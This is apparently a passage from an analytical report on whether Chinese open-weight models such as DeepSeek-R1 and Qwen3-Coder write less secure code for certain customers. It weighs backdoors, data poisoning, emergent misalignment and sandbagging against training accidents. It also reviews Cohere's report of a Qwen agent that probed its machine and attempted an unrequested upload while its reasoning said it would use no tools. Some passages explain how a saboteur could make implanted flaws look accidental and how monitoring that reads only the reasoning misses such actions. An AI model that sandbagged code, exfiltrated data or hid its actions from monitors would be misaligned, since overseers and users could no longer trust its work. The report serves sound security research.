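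A smaller problem is that Booz Allen's task list doesn't match its description. The company describes twenty prompts, each with a Chinese and a Russian version, but lists only twenty entries in total. These form nine pairs and leave two tasks about China with no Russian counterpart. One is a messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora. The other, an app for Chinese whistleblowers, is the example on the company's refusal chart.

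None of this removes the gap between MiniMax and Claude, although a customer whose request is refused can give the work to another model. The appendix is less reliable on how consistent the refusals are, and its errors are a reason for caution about the code scores, which outsiders cannot check.

### Hirundo's attacks on finished apps

Hirundo used only one programming task but tested the resulting code more thoroughly. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had Qwen3-Coder write a web app where people open accounts and save a secret that nobody else should be able to read. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that launches each finished app and runs a set of prepared attacks on it. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if at least one attack worked, so the result does not depend on using a language model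 to judge the code.

Hirundo collected 190 apps for each of five system prompts. Three prompts named the customer as an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor or a Hong Kong democracy group, and two neutral prompts named either nobody or a football fan club. Including the Chinese contractor helps separate the effect of the customer's country from the effect of its being a weapons maker. Hirundo also collected 70 apps for each of the American contractor and neutral prompts after adding an instruction to write secure code.

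Luria's headline figures of 19, 28 and 27 per cent are relative. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the absolute rates in its summary of the study's appendix. The last two columns below are rough calculations from those rates and the number of apps, not Hirundo's own figures.

| Comparison | Rates | 95 per cent interval for the difference | z |
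|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: American v Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 1 to 21 points | 2.2 |
| Leaks private data: Hong Kong group v neutral | Nearly half v about a third | About 1 to 19 points | About 2.3 |
| Hackable, with security instruction: American contractor v neutral | 74% v 59% | 2 to 28 points | 2.2 |

(The second row assumes rates of 47 and 37 per cent, which fit the verbal descriptions and the reported relative increase of 28 per cent.)

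Each gap is barely significant on its own, and the intervals range from almost no difference to a serious problem. The three comparisons use separate sets of apps, so together they are much stronger evidence, with a combined z of about 3.9. That figure is fair only if Hirundo chose the comparisons before seeing the results. The three rows measure different things. One compares the American contractor with a Chinese one, another compares it with a neutral customer, and the Hong Kong row counts leaks instead of successful attacks. Four types of customer and two kinds of failure allow 12 comparisons, even without counting the security instruction, and picking the best three afterwards would overstate the evidence.

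Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and chose the secret-storing service because it showed the clearest gap, according to anoni.net. If all the apps in the main experiment were new, this choice does not distort the rates for that service. But it makes the service a poor guide to the other ten tasks, where the gaps may be smaller or absent.

Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that 59 per cent of even the safest apps, those for the Chinese contractor, could be hacked, so anyone using the model's code would need other checks. Out of 1,000 apps, a Chinese contractor would get 590 hackable ones and an American contractor about 110 more. Some of these apps might never have gone into use, because Hirundo tested every app that ran. BaxBench's own rankings include only apps that pass a full test of whether they work, but Hirundo dropped that requirement because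 this small model often fails the test.

### What removing the political alignment showed

Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political alignment and repeated the experiment. On the company's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. The three gaps in the table were no longer significant. The retrained model built working apps about as often as the original on the ten other programming tasks.

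Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in the model's weights, but CrowdStrike's original experiment had come close to showing that a year earlier. CrowdStrike ran one set of R1 weights on its own machines and changed only the customer's name, so any real difference in the code must have come from how those weights responded to the name.

Hirundo aimed the retraining at political answers, but the difference in code quality seems to have shrunk as well. The simplest explanation is that both behaviours share a cause inside the model, such as a negative association with people Beijing opposes.

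A gap can lose statistical significance without disappearing. To show that retraining changed the gap, Hirundo would need to compare its size before and after, and chance affects both measurements. Even if the American contractor's disadvantage fell from 11 points to exactly zero, the z-score for that change would be only about 1.6. If all three gaps fell to zero, the combined z-score would be about 2.8, which would be good evidence if the comparisons were chosen in advance. Anoni.net also reports that the retrained model still had one significant gap, between the American contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the model now responding to the type of organisation instead of the country.

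Retraining on any large batch of new examples might have had the same effect, by making the model less sensitive to the customer's name. Hirundo could test this by retraining another copy on the same amount of unrelated material. If the gaps remained in that copy, the case for a political cause would be much stronger.

Even a perfect version of this experiment could not show whether the flaws were deliberate. If political training had accidentally made the model write worse code for certain groups, removing that training would fix the code. It would also fix the code if someone at Alibaba had deliberately tied the flaws to those groups, because the flaws would depend on the same political associations. A planted flaw triggered by something unrelated, such as a date, might well survive the retraining, and none of Hirundo's tests would detect it. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that it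 cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

### How the three studies fit together

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the main result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder, 30B version |
| Programming tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Sample | 30,250 requests per model | 1,016 scored runs across five models | 190 apps per prompt in the main test |
| How it found flaws | A language model's score | Scanner, language model and pattern search | Working attacks |
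| Main result | 19% to 27.2% vulnerable | Score up 130% | 59% v 70% hackable |
| Biggest weakness | Rates published for few of 121 combinations | No run counts or intervals for the main result | One task, chosen for its clear gap |

The findings agree most closely on Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen and Hirundo used different tasks and different ways of finding flaws, and both found that it wrote worse code for an American government or defence customer. Booz Allen's figure of 130 per cent is a change in a score. Hirundo's nearest equivalent, 27 per cent, is a change in the share of apps that an attacker could break into, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Hirundo set out to test Booz Allen's result, which makes its experiment a partial replication, and the company hoped to find a problem it could fix.

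The two studies that included DeepSeek models do not support each other nearly as well. CrowdStrike tested R1 and published evidence about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. It also tried the phrase "based in the USA", but does not list it among the phrases that made the code worse. Booz Allen tested the newer V4-Pro and found at most a 20 per cent increase for an American agency. It also used prompts about the same three subjects, but did not publish vulnerability scores for them.

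In Booz Allen's results, the models that refused more political tasks did not consistently have larger gaps in code quality, as they should have if censorship training itself weakened code. MiniMax refused the most, but its code got only slightly worse for the American agency. Qwen3-Coder refused fewer and had by far the largest gap, while Kimi refused about a third and had no gap. Four Chinese models are too few to rule out a connection, and refusals are only one form of censorship. But a buyer could not have used these refusal rates to identify the model with the largest gap.

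Like CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, Hirundo benefits when customers worry about Chinese code. Its interest is the most direct of the three, because it sells the kind of retraining that it reports as successful. But its measurements are the easiest to check, because it used a public benchmark and published the retrained model.

### What independent researchers have found

By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's study and no response from the Qwen team. Academic researchers have tested related questions, mostly without involving politics.

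*The Language of Security* (2026) found that ordinary features of a prompt's wording, and their position in the prompt, significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. This is a reason to doubt the CrowdStrike researchers' assumption that details irrelevant to a task should affect the code's security only if the model is biased. A fairer test of the word "Tibet" would therefore compare it with many other place names in the same position, instead of with a shorter prompt that names no place.

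*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether mentioning the customer's industry changed the security of code, using placebo wording for comparison, and found no significant effect in either direction. The choice of model made a consistent difference, with vulnerability rates from 11.6 to 16.1 per cent among models that reliably produced code. The experiment's baseline had only 235 samples, so it could have missed a small effect. The experiment included DeepSeek-R1, but that model wrote code for only 43 per cent of the prompts. An industry is also a much less provocative detail than Falun Gong.

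*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied demographic details about the user. An automatic scanner found 916 security issues, nearly all of them minor, in 16,117 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The totals ranged from 34 to 71 for different kinds of user, with 48 for the neutral prompt. A company that reported only the lowest and highest totals could have announced a 109 per cent increase, but the researchers saw no systematic pattern in these totals or in those for Google's Gemini 2.5.

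A convincing replication of the Tibet result could use two prompts chosen in advance, with about 410 independent answers to each. That would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent. They would also need to publish the results for every customer they tried, including those that showed no effect.

The same experiment should include American models working for Chinese customers. Booz Allen's design had Claude write code for a Chinese central government agency as well as an American one. The company reports that Claude's code improved for the Americans, but it has not published the score for the Chinese agency.

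## How to tell a deliberate implant from a side effect of training

Suppose CrowdStrike is right that DeepSeek's R1 writes weaker code when its system prompt mentions Tibet. Someone at DeepSeek may have trained it to do so, but political tuning could have had the same effect by accident. The cause could also be a refusal that the model began but didn't complete, or a phrase it had rarely seen in coding requests. Or an outsider could have planted the behaviour in the training data without DeepSeek's knowledge.

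In September 2025, CrowdStrike's possible explanations included secret sabotage, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*. Two months later, CrowdStrike proposed emergent misalignment instead, but said it lacked the information to judge. Its account doesn't describe an experiment that would distinguish between these causes.

A saboteur would want the flaw to appear only in the target's code and to be able to find it again later. That suggests a precise trigger and a recurring flaw, in a model that otherwise works normally. A program that doesn't run wouldn't help a saboteur, because the target would discard it. An obvious security hole would be little better, since the target might close it or an ordinary criminal might exploit it first.

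### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's suggestion is based on an experiment that Betley, Tan and colleagues published in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to those questions.

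The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. Another copy of the model was trained on the same flawed programs, but in its examples the users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that copy gave almost no harmful answers. The harm seems to have come from learning to secretly give flawed code to people who trusted the model. A third copy was trained on examples that contained flawed code only after a trigger, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only after that trigger.

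*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect in many model families, through bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) links it to patterns of activity inside the model that amount to a malicious character. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who took part in the original experiment, describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

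A model trained on flawed code could learn only to write such code, or it could become more harmful in general. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that the general change fits the training examples better and is less easily disrupted. They produced the narrow change by adding a penalty for altering the model's other behaviour. Someone who wants a model to write flawed code but otherwise behave normally may therefore have to train it specifically to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

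R1 doesn't closely match the original experiment. Betley's group trained on bad code and got bad opinions, whereas DeepSeek would have trained on political answers and got bad code. The effect in R1 also depends on certain words, but that kind of dependence can arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in good data and further training on good conduct. All three could leave the bad behaviour in a "backdoor-like form" that appeared only when something in the prompt triggered it.

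There is less evidence that training a model to censor politics also affects the code it writes. Evans tells 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. When researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work, though nobody had trained it to do so. But cheating at programming is much closer to sabotaging code than repeating the official line on Taiwan is. A direct test would be easy, since Naseh and colleagues needed only thirty examples to train a model to censor Taiwan. Someone could ask that model to write programs for Taiwanese customers before and after the training, then compare the results.

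### Unfinished refusals and unfamiliar customers

The conflict that leads R1 to plan a program for Falun Gong and then refuse to write it might sometimes produce a careless program instead. Booz Allen reports that the same trigger could produce a refusal on one attempt and "sandbagged" (deliberately poor) code on the next. Its best example is the MiniMax trace in which the model cited a rule against military work, then wrote code that used six libraries that don't exist. Semgrep, a common code scanner, gave that program more warnings than any other in MiniMax's provocative tests.

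That is one program, which the company chose as an illustration. The prompt named no customer, and the model was reacting to a request for missile software. Kimi is a counterexample because it also refused political tasks, but its code for an American agency did not get worse.

If unfinished refusals are the cause, the bad programs should come mostly from attempts with policy discussion in the reasoning trace. An investigator could sort R1's programs for Falun Gong by whether their traces contain such discussion and compare the flaws. The investigator could also begin the reasoning with the neutral words that Naseh and colleagues used to get past R1's censorship, and see whether this also improves the code.

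Unfamiliar wording might cause the same flaws without any political motive. Few people ask for payment software for a bank in Tibet, and models write worse code after all sorts of trivial changes to a prompt. TechSpot gives a related theory, that DeepSeek may have trained on worse code from some parts of the world. This would fit the finding that R1 wrote its most secure code for customers in the United States, which is awkward for the theory of a plot against America. But there can't be much code on the web that is identifiably Tibetan, so it is hard to see how R1 would have learned that such code is poor.

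Models can also adapt their answers to the customer's country. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, added a system prompt saying that the model was deployed inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The test covered political opinions, not code, but it shows that a model may treat customers differently because it was trained to give answers that each audience is likely to expect.

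### Poisoning by someone outside the company

Developers screen training data partly to keep out poison, but the screening can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test of Anthropic's defences in which researchers had a Claude model write training data. The data passed a monitor similar to the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

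Testing a suspect batch separately may not help either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. A developer could test the poisoned batch, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the batch to the rest of the training data. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models, so they don't show that the same thing happens in pretraining or in a model of R1's size.

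The finding also suggests how a backdoor might arise without anyone planting it. Developers often train one model on the answers of several specialised ones. If one specialised model has an unwanted behaviour that nobody has noticed, Clarke and colleagues suggest, the new model might learn that behaviour only for that model's subject, because the other models' answers show normal behaviour on other subjects. They have not tested this, but if they are right, a sharp trigger is weaker evidence of intent than it looks.

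A poisoner and a dishonest developer could put the same payload in a model, so the model's behaviour can't show which of them did it. Other companies' models may offer a clue, because poisoned text on the public web can reach every developer that collects it and might cause the same peculiar flaw in each of their models. Poison from a single supplier of training data would not leave this sign.

### The tests and what each explanation predicts

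The table gives the usual pattern for each explanation. The first column covers implants by both developers and poisoners, since the two differ only in the row on unrelated models.

| Test | Deliberate implant | Emergent misalignment | Unfinished refusal | Unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sharp is the trigger? | Usually sharp | Usually follows meaning: related words have some effect | Follows how strongly the model tends to refuse | Follows how odd the phrase is |
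| Is it the same flaw each time? | Often, and the implanter can use it | Varied, but harmful | Varied; some programs are incomplete | Varied |
| Do mirrored customers get the same drop? | No, only the target | Only if training gave both a bad name | Only if the model tends to refuse both | Yes, if both are equally unfamiliar |
| Do equally odd neutral prompts cause a drop? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is it in the base model? | Only if someone poisoned the pretraining data | No, it starts with tuning | No, it starts with tuning | Yes |
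| Is it in unrelated models? | No, unless they share poisoned data | Only after similar tuning | Only where they refuse similar requests | Probably |
| Does asking for secure code close the gap? | Not if the implanter prepared for it | Perhaps not | Probably in part | Probably |
| Do answers to other kinds of question become harmful? | No, if the implant is only for code | Yes | No, but expect more refusals | No |

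### How sharp the change is

In Khilar's experiments, a planted trigger worked almost every time. The published code results are much weaker. Suppose an implant spoils a share *p* of the programs that would otherwise have been sound. R1's rates for the plain prompt and for the Tibetan control system then give:

0.190 + 0.810 × p = 0.272, so p ≈ 0.10

If an implant explained the whole rise, it would have to introduce flaws into about one in ten programs that would otherwise be sound. The share falls to about one in eighteen when the comparison is with control systems whose location isn't specified. For Qwen3-Coder, the same calculation using Hirundo's rates for the American and Chinese contractors gives slightly more than one in four.

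That counts against a crude implant, but an attacker who needs only one way in might be content to spoil one program in ten. If a customer has the model write 20 programs that would otherwise be sound, the chance that the implant spoils at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

Testing words close to the trigger would be more informative than measuring the size of the drop in code quality. If "Lhasa", "the Dalai Lama" and "Tibetan Plateau" all make R1's code somewhat worse, the model is responding to a subject. If only the exact phrase "based in Tibet" has any effect, someone may have chosen that phrase. CrowdStrike tried eight places and groups but no close variants, and neither Booz Allen nor Hirundo has published such a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that planted triggers can also be inexact, so an effect that weakens gradually as the wording moves away from the trigger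 would suggest an accident but not prove one.

### Which flaws appear

A side effect of training should make many kinds of flaw more common, while an implant might increase only one kind. Testing this requires a count of flaws by type for each customer, which CrowdStrike and Booz Allen have not published.

CrowdStrike's examples look more like carelessness. Every version of the Uyghur website had severe flaws, but the flaws varied, and only 35 per cent of the versions scrambled stored passwords badly or not at all. Anyone who opened the administrator's page could have discovered that it needed no login. The payment program for the Tibetan bank wasn't valid PHP, so it might not have run.

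The same program also contained secret values written directly into the code, a mistake that programmers and models both often make. It would be far more suspicious if the same unusual value appeared in many programs written for Tibetan customers and in nobody else's, because anyone who knew the value could get into all of them. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the values repeated. Repetition would also be suspicious in the nonexistent libraries that MiniMax made up. If a model regularly invented the same unlikely name for one type of customer, an attacker could publish a malicious library under that name and wait for those customers to install it. Booz Allen counts six made-up libraries but doesn't name them.

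The strongest sign of intent would be a flaw that only someone with secret knowledge could exploit, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, the American random number generator. Nothing in the published code results resembles that. Hirundo broke into its apps with ready-made attacks from a public benchmark, so any competent intruder could have done the same.

Booz Allen calls the flaws it found "highly obfuscated" and writes of "tradecraft", but concedes in the same document that it has no proof of intent. Its evidence for concealment is that standard scanners missed the flaws. But scanners mostly look for known bad patterns and also miss many honest mistakes. For instance, a scanner can't easily detect that a page should have been open only to administrators.

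### Mirrored and neutral customers

A mirrored prompt changes the country or group and keeps everything else the same. Frank mirrored political questions by matching Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University, Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. For coding prompts, a tester could match Falun Gong with Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Russia has banned. These tests need large samples. In Frank's first screen, which used eight prompts per condition, many models seemed to treat Chinese subjects differently, but most of these effects disappeared with 32 prompts per condition.

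The best mirrored comparison of code so far is Hirundo's, between an American and a Chinese defence contractor. Reluctance to help weapons makers can't explain the gap, because both are defence contractors. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain it either, because "US defense contractor" is surely the more common phrase in English. The remaining explanation is some association with the country, which might come from political tuning, a guess about what the audience expects, or an implant.

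Booz Allen used its Russian prompts only to test whether models would refuse. Its main document lists a Russian defence contractor among the types of user, but none of the five detailed user descriptions in the technical appendix is Russian. The American description states that the model's code will undergo "rigorous security review" and must meet federal standards, while the neutral one gives no guidance on security, so comparing the two would not separate the effect of nationality from the effect of asking for secure code. The Chinese description has security language that matches the American one and would be a fair comparison, but Booz Allen has published no separate vulnerability scores for these descriptions. It labels its 130 per cent result for Qwen3-Coder with a much shorter phrase, "for a United States federal agency".

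In the published results, R1 wrote its worst code for Islamic State, a group almost every government opposes. That fits a general bad association or an unfinished refusal much better than an implant aimed at Beijing's particular enemies. CrowdStrike also tested several Western models but published their vulnerability rates only for the plain prompt, so outsiders can't compare how those models react to the other customers.

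The largest gap in these experiments is the lack of neutral prompts as unusual as the politically sensitive ones. A football fan club is neutral, but its request for a website is ordinary. A fair match for an industrial control system in Tibet would be one in Greenland or Bhutan. None of the three companies has published results for prompts like these.

### Where the effect begins

DeepSeek has released the base model for R1, which is the version after pretraining and before any tuning. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but a tester could give it the opening lines of a program, with a comment saying who the program is for, and let it write the rest. If the base model already wrote worse code for Tibet, the cause would be in the pretraining text, either ordinary patterns or deliberate poisoning. If the weakness appeared only after tuning, suspicion would shift to DeepSeek's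 tuning, which could have introduced it accidentally or deliberately.

Comparing successive releases of a model could help tell an implant from a side effect. A weakness that grew as the company tightened its political tuning would look like a side effect. One that appeared suddenly in a single release, while the political answers stayed the same, would need another explanation. Outsiders can compare only released versions, and developers keep most intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) private.

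CrowdStrike came closest to this test with a smaller model, built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, which had similar biases. According to earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, one model can pick up a trait from another's output when the output has no visible connection to the trait, but only if both models share the same base. R1 and Llama don't, so either R1's answers contained the bias in some visible form or Llama already had it. The obvious control is Llama before it was trained on R1's answers. CrowdStrike did test an unnamed Western model of the same size, 70 billion parameters, but published no figures for how it treated Tibet or Falun Gong.

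### Asking for secure code

If a model writes insecure code because the prompt distracted it, a reminder about security should help. Hirundo tried this with Qwen3-Coder, and the apps it wrote for the American contractor were still easier to hack than those it wrote for a neutral customer. Luria presents this as a sign that the problem is stubborn.

The test is informative only if the security reminder makes the code safer for at least some customers. The American contractor's apps were hackable 70 per cent of the time without the reminder and 74 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the second group had only 70 apps. A small model may not know how to write the app safely for anyone. It would be more informative to test a stronger model whose code for neutral customers clearly improves when they ask for security. If its code for the disfavoured customer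 did not improve as well, it would be hard to argue that distraction was the cause.

### Whether other tasks suffer

Emergent misalignment should affect more than code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* defines it as bad behaviour that appears outside the subject of the training and reflects a real change in conduct, not a loss of ability. CrowdStrike reports only on R1's programming, but a researcher could easily test other subjects by putting "run by Uyghurs" in the system prompt, asking for medical or financial advice, and checking whether the advice becomes harmful.

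The second half of the definition also matters because weak code may just be bad work. If the programs for Tibet also fail to do their job more often, the model has become less competent, and an unfinished refusal or odd wording is the more likely cause. It is more troubling if the programs work well and are only less secure. Hirundo set aside the full test of whether the code works, but that test would help distinguish these cases if the company reported the results for each customer.

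The reasoning about Falun Gong that CrowdStrike quotes reads as if the model is about to refuse. Nothing in it resembles the "bad boy persona" that Evans describes or a plan to harm anyone.

### What the results favour so far

The evidence supports different explanations for the two models. R1 wrote its worst code for Islamic State, a group it also refused to help most of the time, and its best code for Americans. Some of its bad programs were broken in ways that would help nobody. An unfinished refusal fits these facts at least as well as emergent misalignment, the explanation CrowdStrike suggested, and both fit better than a deliberate implant.

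The Qwen3-Coder result is harder to dismiss, because the difference between the American and Chinese contractors held up in a good mirrored test, though narrowly and on only one task. Removing the political alignment appeared to close the gap, which suggests a political cause but doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Luria calls the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either company did. A side effect of training remains the more likely explanation, mainly because the flaws are ordinary ones that any intruder could exploit and because political tuning is known to be present.

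### What behaviour cannot prove

A careful saboteur would know about these tests and could choose common flaws, add them to a small share of programs, and tie them to subjects that Chinese models already handle badly. An investigator who found the pattern would probably conclude that political tuning had gone wrong. Censorship would then give the saboteur cover, even though it is weak evidence either way about whether a saboteur exists.

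This limits how reassuring the tests can be. Suppose every accident passed them, along with the 40 per cent of implants designed to look like accidents, and all other implants failed. A pass would then lower a 1 per cent probability of sabotage only to about 0.4 per cent.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and accuse an innocent company. *Conditional misalignment* found that accidental training effects can stay hidden until a narrow trigger appears, so a narrow trigger alone does not prove a deliberate implant.

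A third possibility is that a developer or an intelligence service discovers a model accidentally writing weak code for American agencies and decides to leave it that way. Every behavioural test would correctly point to a side effect of training. The bad intent would lie in the decision not to fix the problem, which might show in the company's internal messages or in a long delay after someone reported it.

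Proof of intent would have to come mostly from outside the model. Examining the weights might reveal a trigger, but not why it is there. Training data would be better evidence, especially a set of examples that paired American customers with flawed programs and everyone else with sound ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests one way to find such examples, which is to match a harmful answer to the training examples responsible by comparing how the answer and each example would change the model's weights during training. Even if the examples were found, they might not show whether an employee wrote them on purpose, bought them from a dishonest supplier or collected them from the web.

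Instructions to staff, records of who added which data, and testimony from people who were there could settle whether a behavior was implanted deliberately. The secret marking in Claude Code was easy to attribute because outsiders could read the program and an Anthropic engineer explained its purpose. Foreign investigators have little power to obtain records from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and an employee who disclosed a secret state order would take a great personal risk.

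## The Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing

The coding experiments measured small differences across hundreds of programs. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere reported a single incident that looked much more like an attack. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. Just before, the model had written in its reasoning trace that it would not use any tools.

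### What the model did

Cohere was running the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule to detect someone downloading a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then running it. Antipov (2026), in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, points out that writing such a rule doesn't require an agent to examine its machine or go online.

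The Qwen model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked whether curl and similar programs were installed, and read the machine's network settings. Then it issued a command to upload the text "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a bucket, or named storage area, on Alibaba Cloud. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, adds that the model checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no outside connection.

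Running the weights on a private server doesn't prevent such an upload. An agent program runs the model's text as commands, and those commands can reach any network that the agent's tools can reach (Bartlett 2026, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*).

The upload was a placeholder that contained nothing secret. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command did not include the folder listing or the network settings. But an intruder might well test a connection with harmless data before sending anything valuable, so the placeholder doesn't clear the model of suspicion.

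Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was most disturbed that the model's reasoning gave no warning, according to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*. A company that monitored only the reasoning would have missed the attempt. But Antipov reports that the model also made up an earlier exchange of messages, which suggests confusion at least as much as concealment.

### How often it happens

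Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests and estimated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. If the rate is based on the one attempt that Cohere described, it is very uncertain. One event in 100,000 calls is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At those rates, the same service would see from two or three attempts a week to more than 500. The estimate also assumes that everyday work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did, and the attempt it described came during a task about curl.

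When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. This fits a rare accident, whereas a dependable trigger like those in Khilar's experiments would probably have worked again. The rerun is therefore evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor. It provides little evidence about a backdoor designed to activate rarely and at random, although such a backdoor would be a poor way to spy on a chosen target.

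### How training could have caused it

Cohere said it could not tell whether Alibaba had intended this behaviour or whether it was left over from training. It acknowledged that the model might have picked up such network requests from examples involving training environments.

Developers train agents in simulated workplaces, where a model receives a task and a computer, issues commands, and earns a score for the result. Alibaba's simulations might well save files to Alibaba's cloud. If the upload commands appeared in the text the model learned from, the model could later repeat one in an unrelated job. "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" looks like something a programmer would type to test a connection.

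Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). He found it "really hard to assign intention or motivation" to such behaviour. Franzen quotes Adam Karvonen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Truthful AI, who called the report "overblown" and guessed that the upload was a training artifact.

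This explanation makes the Beijing address seem less sinister. Many developers told Cohere that an American model might just as easily try to save a file to Amazon's cloud. Another AI developer, Eugene Cheah, asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it wrote code pointing back to the environment where Cohere had trained it.

Some critics went further and said the model was doing its job. An anonymous developer who writes detection rules for a living called the incident a "nothingburger", because analysts often perform a harmless version of an attack to see whether a rule will catch it. This could explain why the model looked for curl, but it doesn't explain the upload well. Franzen points out that the rule was meant to catch a download followed by a script running, while the model tried to send a file out. Testing the rule also wouldn't have required a server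 in Beijing.

The bucket may not have existed. After a user on X posted an error message from Alibaba Cloud, Franzen sent a request to the same address and received the reply "The specified bucket does not exist." This doesn't prove that the bucket never existed, since someone could have deleted it after Cohere's test. An address that never worked would be useless to a spy, but a model could easily invent one by combining pieces of real addresses from its training data.

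### Completing a command that someone else began

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's output and letting the model continue. It gave Qwen the start of its own command and collected hundreds of completions.

Constantin reports that the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254 in 23 to 36 per cent of them. Machines on the main American clouds fetch their temporary access keys from this address. Cohere interpreted the model's use of it as an attempt to steal credentials, but conceded that this did not prove intent. Legitimate cloud software also fetches keys from the address, so a model trained on a lot of code will have seen it often.

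Cohere then added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist of suspicious destinations rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. An Alibaba file-transfer service was the most common of these hosts.

Critics told TechCrunch that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour Cohere was looking for. The jump to 92 per cent supports them, since a curl command that saves a download needs an address, and a model that knows how to use curl will supply one. The watchlist figure is more informative, but less dramatic than it looks. If both percentages are shares of all completions, the number of addresses rose 23-fold, while the proportion with watchlisted hosts only doubled, from about an eighth (0.5 ÷ 4) to a quarter (23 ÷ 92).

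Cohere correctly replied that the original upload attempt had happened without prefilling. The criticism weakens Cohere's conclusion about the cause, but not the evidence that the attempt happened. It also applies to the claim by Nick Frosst, another co-founder, that Qwen models in general "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", since Cohere had only one unprompted case from one model.

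After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw output and a script to reproduce its tests. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic who studied this material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

Cohere would benefit if governments grew warier of Qwen. It competes with Alibaba for business customers, and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its models to governments as "sovereign AI". In its post, Cohere promoted those models and asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. But Cohere published its data, which makes its claims much easier to check than Booz Allen's.

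### Check Point's 64 replays

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own investigation, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers cut off the recorded session in the upload command, after the placeholder text but before the address, and had the model finish the command 64 times. If someone had trained the model to send files to a particular server in this situation, it should have repeatedly produced that server's address.

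The Qwen model did not try to upload a file to Beijing. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid and others resembling local network addresses. The most common host could have appeared at most 13 times (64 − 51), or in about 20 per cent of the completions, because each of the other 51 appeared at least once. An implant that used its intended server nine times out of ten would practically never produce so many different hosts.

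The varied destinations fit a model that has learned what an upload command looks like and makes up a plausible destination each time. An implant could also use many servers, so that blocking one would not stop it, but its owner would gain nothing from data sent to an invalid address or to another machine on the victim's own network.
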